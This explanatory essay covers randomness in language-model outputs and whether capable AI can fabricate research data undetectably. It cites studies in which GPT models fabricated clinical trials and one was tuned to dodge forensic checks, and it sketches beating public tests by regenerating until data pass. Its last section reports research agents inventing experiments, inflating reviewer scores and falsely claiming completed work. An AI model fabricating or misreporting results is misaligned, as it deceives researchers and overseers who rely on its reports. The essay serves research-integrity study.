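The most reliable remedy is to let the model write and run a short program. Python includes a well-tested random number generator that a model can use with a line or two of code. The program does the arithmetic, so large numbers are no longer a problem.

A model that runs code to generate random numbers can still repeat itself if the seed is fixed. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and asked for one digit per conversation. The models wrote reasonable programs that set no seed, but the same values kept coming back. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox started every run with a fixed seed. A program that draws one digit and stops would then give the same digit each time, even with a good generator.

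A fixed seed is harder to notice when a program draws many numbers at once. A thousand digits from one run would pass the usual tests, but a second run would produce the same sequence. In one reply, Qwen3-32B introduced this problem itself by setting the seed to 42 in a program it wrote to generate 1,024 random digits.

The researchers then told the models to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably, and its digits were close to uniform. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes left out the line that sets the seed, so their answers remained biased to varying degrees. Clock seeds can also repeat if many requests run at almost the same moment. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest giving models a generator that keeps running between requests, so that no request needs a new seed.

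The biases described so far are in the numbers that a model writes itself. The model can avoid them by calling a properly seeded random number generator, just as a person with poor intuitions about chance can roll a die. But Irregular's coding agents sometimes wrote passwords themselves when they could have used a generator.

A model's report that it used a random number generator isn't good evidence that it did. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have both reported results from generators they had no means of running. A user can check by looking for the program and its output in the conversation record.

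## Would a capable system fabricate data undetectably?

A model that can run code can get better random numbers than any person can invent. To fabricate data undetectably, it would need digits that look random and a whole data set that looks like the result of a real experiment. Cryptographic random number generators largely solve the problem of the digits, but whether the whole data set looks real depends on the fabricator's knowledge of the world.

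### Digits from a good generator

The seed of a pseudo-random generator determines all of its output, so the output isn't truly random. Suppose a program expands a seed of 256 bits into 1,000 digits. It has $2^{256}$ possible seeds, so it can produce at most about $10^{77}$ of the $10^{1000}$ possible lists. The total variation distance between its output and true randomness is therefore almost exactly 1. A tester could in principle try every seed to see whether any produces the list in question, but a computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need more than $10^{51}$ years.

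In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed a standard of randomness that takes the tester's limits into account. Let $G(s)$ be the generator's output for a random seed $s$, let $U$ be a truly random list of the same length, and let $T$ be a test that returns 1 for a suspicious list and 0 otherwise. The output is *computationally indistinguishable* from random if the gap

$$\left|\,P[T(G(s)) = 1] - P[T(U) = 1]\,\right|$$

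is negligible for every test that runs in a feasible time. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any such power.

The definition covers every feasible test, including tests nobody has invented yet. A chi-square test with a 5 percent cutoff flags about 5 percent of truly random lists. If it flagged noticeably more of the generator's lists, it would be a feasible test that tells the two apart, so the generator wouldn't meet the definition. The same applies to counts of repeats, the phi index and any other digit test.

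The guarantee depends on cryptographers' assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and it doesn't apply to every generator in common use. For example, anyone who has seen 624 consecutive full outputs of Python's default generator can predict the rest. But the last digits of a few hundred measurements reveal much less of the generator's output, and Python also offers a cryptographic generator.

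Digit tests therefore can't catch a fabricator who uses a good generator properly, with a fresh seed for each data set, as long as genuine digits would be uniform too. Statistical tests also couldn't catch a whole data set drawn from exactly the distribution that real data follow, but the fabricator would still have to find out what that distribution is.

### Haldane's three orders of faking

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described this problem in a 1941 satirical essay, "The Faking of Genetical Results", reprinted in The Longest Now's *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (2012). In it, a dishonest student asks a mathematician how to fake the results of breeding experiments, and the mathematician explains three orders of faking.

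Suppose a theory predicts four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1, and the student wants to report 1,600 animals. Reporting exactly 900, 300, 300 and 100 would look suspicious. With four types, the chi-square should average 3, so first-order faking means choosing totals that give a value near 3. Totals of 880, 315, 290 and 115 give an unremarkable chi-square of 3.8.

Second-order faking applies the same idea to each family. If the 1,600 animals came from 20 families, the 20 chi-squares should add up to about 60, with a standard deviation of about 11. A student who kept every family close to the predicted ratio might get a sum of 10, which is far too low, even though the overall totals look fine.

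Third-order faking concerns how chi-square values vary between families. In real data, about one family in 20 should have a chi-square above 7.8. If every family had a chi-square of exactly 3, the sum would equal the expected 60, but the values would vary too little.

Haldane also describes how a student might drift into faking. In one family that should be half black and half white, the student counts 19 black mice and 6 white ones, decides that the cage door must have been open, and leaves the family out. A split at least that lopsided happens about 1.5 percent of the time, so at least one should appear in about a quarter of experiments with 20 such families. Discarding these families makes the remaining data too regular.

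The mathematician T. W. Körner, who reprinted the essay in a textbook, added that cheaters could now evade statistical detection. Higher-order faking used to require a great deal of calculation, but computers have made it easy. A program that draws each animal at random with the predicted probabilities gets all three orders right, and nobody has to calculate a chi-square.

But real animals may not follow the theory that the program simulates. If one type of offspring is more likely to die before the biologist counts it, real counts will differ from 9:3:3:1 in a way the simulation leaves out. A computer can easily imitate chance, but the fabricator still has to know what else affects the numbers.

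### When random digits are the wrong digits

People often round numbers when they report them honestly, so perfectly random digits can be a sign of fabrication. In 2021 Data Colada and a team of anonymous researchers examined a field experiment from a 2012 paper on honesty. An insurance company had asked 13,488 customers to report the mileage on their cars, and the data file also contained an earlier reading for each car.

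Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, as expected when people estimate. In the later readings, these endings were no more common than any others, so a customer was as likely to report 17,498 miles as 17,500. An ordinary last-digit test would have been misleading, because it would have passed the later readings and failed the earlier ones.

The miles driven between the two readings were just as odd. They were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, whereas most real drivers cover moderate distances and a few drive a great deal. For the first car, 1,339 customers were recorded as driving between 45,000 and 50,000 miles, and none as driving more than 50,000.

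Data Colada infers that someone created the later readings by adding a random whole number between 0 and 50,000 to each earlier one. This would explain the missing rounding, because adding uniform random numbers erases any pattern in the original last digits. If an earlier reading ends in 0, the sum has the same last digit as the random number. If it ends in 7, the last digit shifts up by seven, wrapping around after 9, but all ten digits remain equally likely.

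Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in a different font. These weren't rounded either, and they closely matched the readings in the original font. Each of the 22 customers with four cars whose readings were in the original font had a counterpart in the other half whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. None of a million simulations produced two halves this similar. Data Colada concludes that someone copied the original half, added small random numbers to it and fabricated all the later readings. It also says that the data alone can't show who did this.

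A fabricator who thought about rounding could have imitated it. To do so convincingly, the fabricator would have needed to know how many customers round, whether they round to hundreds or thousands, and whether someone who rounds for one car also rounds for the others.

### Getting the variables to fit together

That last question is about a *joint distribution*, which describes how likely each combination of values is. A data set with 13 variables has 78 pairs of variables and 286 groups of three, and real values can be related in any of them. Missing values and measurement errors can also be related to the other variables. For example, sicker patients may miss more appointments.

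In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could imitate a database of 6,166 surgical patients in Seoul. Their purpose was legitimate, since artificial records let researchers and students work without exposing real patients. When they gave the model only descriptions of the variables, its patients weighed 97 kg on average and half had diabetes, compared with 62 kg and 10 percent for the real patients. In most categories, the model had split patients evenly among the options.

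When given the real averages, spreads and percentages, GPT-4o matched 12 of the 13 variables. The exception was body mass index, which averaged 23.32 in the real data and 23.60 in the model's data.

Barr and colleagues didn't test whether the variables were properly related, but their figures suggest an explanation. If the model drew heights and weights independently, the average BMI should be about

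$$\frac{\bar w}{\bar h^2}\left(1 + \frac{3\sigma_h^2}{\bar h^2}\right) = \frac{61.70}{1.624^2} \times 1.008 \approx 23.58$$

where $\bar w$ and $\bar h$ are the average weight and height and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of height, about 8.4 cm. This is almost exactly what the model produced. In real life taller people tend to be heavier, which lowers the average BMI slightly and reduces its spread a lot. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 3.6 for the real patients and 5.2 for the model's. GPT-4o therefore probably got each column right but missed the link between them.

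An investigator who compared the spreads of BMI would usually detect such an error with 100 patients in each group, but one who compared the averages would need about 4,000. Spread also exposed the invented Stroop data in Hartgerink's study.

Measurement error causes a similar problem. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) describes programs that GPT-5.2 wrote to simulate measurements from a short circuit. The simulated voltage, current and resistance obeyed Ohm's law to within about $10^{-17}$ ohms, while real measurements deviated from it by about $6 \times 10^{-3}$ ohms. The program had calculated the resistance from the voltage and current, so the resistance could not have an independent error.

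One circuit is too little evidence for Kimuya and colleagues' conclusion that language models can't produce valid data for truly new experiments. A program could easily add separate errors to each reading, but the simulated voltages would be harder to fix. Even when the model received the full experimental procedure, they were all below 0.3 volts, outside the range where the circuit's diodes have their main effect.

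### Clinical trials made with GPT models

The most direct tests come from eye surgeons who had GPT models fabricate clinical trial data. In 2023, Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues used GPT-4, which could run Python, to invent data on 300 patients who had received one of two kinds of corneal transplant. The data wrongly showed that one operation was better.

AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a repost of a *Nature* news report, describes how the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu checked the data. They found that many patients' names didn't match their sex, measurements before and after surgery were uncorrelated, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The eye-imaging test values, however, passed a check for non-random patterns.

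In the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, the researcher Wjst reported seven flaws in the same data. No values were missing, some operations took place on weekends, and one measure of vision had only five different values. The second and third digits of two variables were also unevenly distributed. Many patients were exactly 17, possibly because a program had raised every lower age to 17. If so, some of the surplus of 7s came from that rule rather than from a preference for the digit.

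Wilkinson treated the lack of correlation between vision before and after surgery as one of the suspicious signs, but Wjst didn't expect a high correlation. Wjst said a real clinical data set would have helped as a comparison.

Wjst then joined some of the original team for a larger test. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o fabricate 12 data sets for three imaginary eye studies. A total of 304 checks found 103 marks of fabrication, including these:

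| Mark of fabrication | Number |
|---|---|
| Names that didn't match the patient's sex | 12 |
| First visits on weekends | 12 |
| Correlations below 0.1 between study variables | 12 |
| Errors in calculating ages | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspiciously shaped distributions | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

Most of these involve facts about the world rather than randomness. A good random number generator doesn't supply a hospital's calendar or the link between names and sex.

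The team then built a customized version of the model to avoid such marks and made 12 more data sets. The 304 checks found only 14 marks, and four of the data sets passed as authentic. If 14 marks fell at random among 12 data sets, three or four sets would have none. The four that passed may therefore have been lucky rather than better made.

This shows that a model available in 2024 could remove most of the signs of fabrication that investigators were known to look for. It doesn't show that the data would pass a new test, because the refinement targeted the same checks the team later repeated. The sample is also small, and four successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. Since all 24 data sets were fabricated, the results don't show how often the same checks would flag a genuine trial.

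Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes without special preparation, though these studies did not test this.

### Fabricated tables of results

*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) tested whether fabricated data can be detected in the tables of scientific papers. The researchers had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language technology, including results from experiments that never took place, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by people on similar topics.

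The main measure uses a small language model to calculate how surprising a table's numbers are compared with its headings and labels. In fabricated papers, the headings looked conventional, but the numbers were more often unusual for such a table. It also helped to check for simpler signs, since fabricated tables had too many repeated values and orderly progressions, and less consistent differences between neighboring values than real tables.

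A detector trained on labeled examples to combine these signs scored an AUROC of 0.987 on additional GPT-4o papers. It caught 93 percent of them while wrongly flagging about 5 percent of the human papers. On papers by GPT-5.2, its AUROC fell to 0.883, and it caught only 22 percent at a similar false-alarm rate.

The detector's training included no GPT-5.2 papers, which may explain part of that drop, so the drop doesn't prove that newer models fabricate more convincingly. But an investigator often won't know which model a fabricator used, and in that case the lower figure is more relevant. If 20 of 1,000 papers were fabricated, the detector would catch about four of them and wrongly flag more than 50 honest papers.

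People didn't do well either. Three doctoral students who saw 50 tables without the surrounding papers had an AUROC of only 0.66.

The models in this study wrote their numbers directly as text. A program that simulated an experiment and printed its results would avoid some of these signs, but its author would still have to decide how large and how uneven the improvements should be.

### Can detection from numbers alone keep up?

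Warnings from people who deal with research fraud today support Körner's view that the cheaters have won. Wilkinson warned in the *Nature* report that better AI might soon offer ways around checks like his. Bernd Pulverer, the chief editor of *EMBO Reports*, agreed, and said that people could easily use AI to evade a screening method once they knew what it checked. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient data can be plausible enough to avoid automated flags.

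A capable system could probably get fabricated data past any fixed, public test by running the test first and discarding the data sets that fail. If the test catches 80 percent of the fabricated data sets, the system needs about five attempts on average to produce one that passes. Adding another public test only increases the number of attempts needed.

The opposing argument is that real data have too many properties for anyone to list, let alone imitate. Haldane suggested that the number of independent tests of randomness grows with the number of observations, though slowly. Even a small error in the fabricator's understanding of the world becomes detectable with enough data, if the tester checks the right property. An investigator can also keep a test secret or invent one after the data are published.

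One weakness of this argument is that the investigator also needs to know what real data look like. For a common measurement such as blood pressure, the investigator can compare the suspicious data with many genuine records, but a model can learn from any that are public. For a new kind of experiment, there are no genuine records to compare with or learn from. Fabricated results that fit a plausible theory may then be impossible to reject from the numbers alone, even if they later turn out to be wrong.

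Detecting fabrication from numbers alone therefore works best when the investigator has relevant genuine data that the fabricator has never seen. Pitt and Hill had such data in the notebooks of other laboratory members. Greater capability would help a system make fuller use of public information, but it wouldn't reveal the quirks of a particular laboratory's equipment or the habits of its staff unless the system also had access to information about them.

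### Evidence outside the numbers

An investigator can also ask whether the experiment happened. Wjst points out that the invented transplant trial would have had no study registry entry and no backup data to show a commission that asked. A real trial usually leaves records with several organizations, such as a hospital, an ethics committee and a laboratory.

The journal editor Miyakawa found that requests for raw data can be effective even when the reported numbers look good. Some authors who failed that check may have kept poor records rather than fabricated data, so the result doesn't measure how common fabrication was.

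Raw data can be fabricated too. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026), an article on materials science, reports a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones by eye. Their accuracy was between 40 and 51 percent, no better than guessing. A computer analysis might have done better, but an image that looks authentic is weak evidence that someone used a microscope. The article still argues that science needs more raw data, because without it there is nothing to check a result against.

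An instrument's log is most useful when the suspected fabricator couldn't have altered it. One way to ensure this is to have the instrument digitally sign each reading. Forging a signature without the instrument's secret key is infeasible if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A good generator's digits are undetectable under the same assumption. A valid signature would show that the instrument recorded the reading, but not that it was measuring the right sample.

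Replication doesn't depend on the original records. Haldane's essay mentions Franz Moewus, a biologist in Berlin whose counts of algae agreed with theory almost impossibly well. Haldane did not quite accuse him of fraud. Other scientists kept citing Moewus until 1953, according to Körner, but nobody ever managed to repeat his experiments.

Körner thought the prospect of replication might be enough to deter fraud in physics and biology, but not in sociology and experimental psychology. Replication is also slow and expensive, and a failed replication doesn't prove fabrication, since honest results can be wrong. And replication can't expose someone who invents data for an effect that turns out to be real.

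### What AI research agents do in practice

A system that could fabricate data carefully might still invent measurements as carelessly as Irregular's coding agents invented passwords. Some evidence comes from AI research agents, language models that plan and run experiments and write papers about the results.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that a coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced fabricated or invalid results in 80 percent of cases, often after its code failed to run. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that revised its papers in response to an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more experiments, the agent often invented them, and its review scores rose. Telling it not to invent results didn't reliably stop it unless it also had enough information about the real ones.

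In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 117 papers by three agents. The reported results didn't match the agents' own files in 5 percent of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31 percent by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77 percent by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code.

Supervision by another agent can help catch fabricated results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The agent in charge had instructions to double-check the others' work, and it caught all five before the final draft.

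In the largest recent test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents the same 15 open scientific problems and reported that 114 of the 135 papers they produced failed an integrity check. In 85 papers, some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some piece of work. Only two papers presented results typed into the code as if the program had calculated them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, while six of the nine agents never passed.

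Most of the wrong numbers in these papers weren't invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical statements from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The overall failure rate is uncertain because an AI judge decided which papers passed, and a second judge passed twice as many in a sample of 30.

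None of these studies asked an agent to deceive anyone, so they don't show how well an agent could hide a deliberate fabrication. The agents left behind the code and logs that exposed their errors. Checking only whether a reported number appears somewhere in those files would have missed at least 87 percent of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues identified, so a reviewer has to find out which run produced each number.
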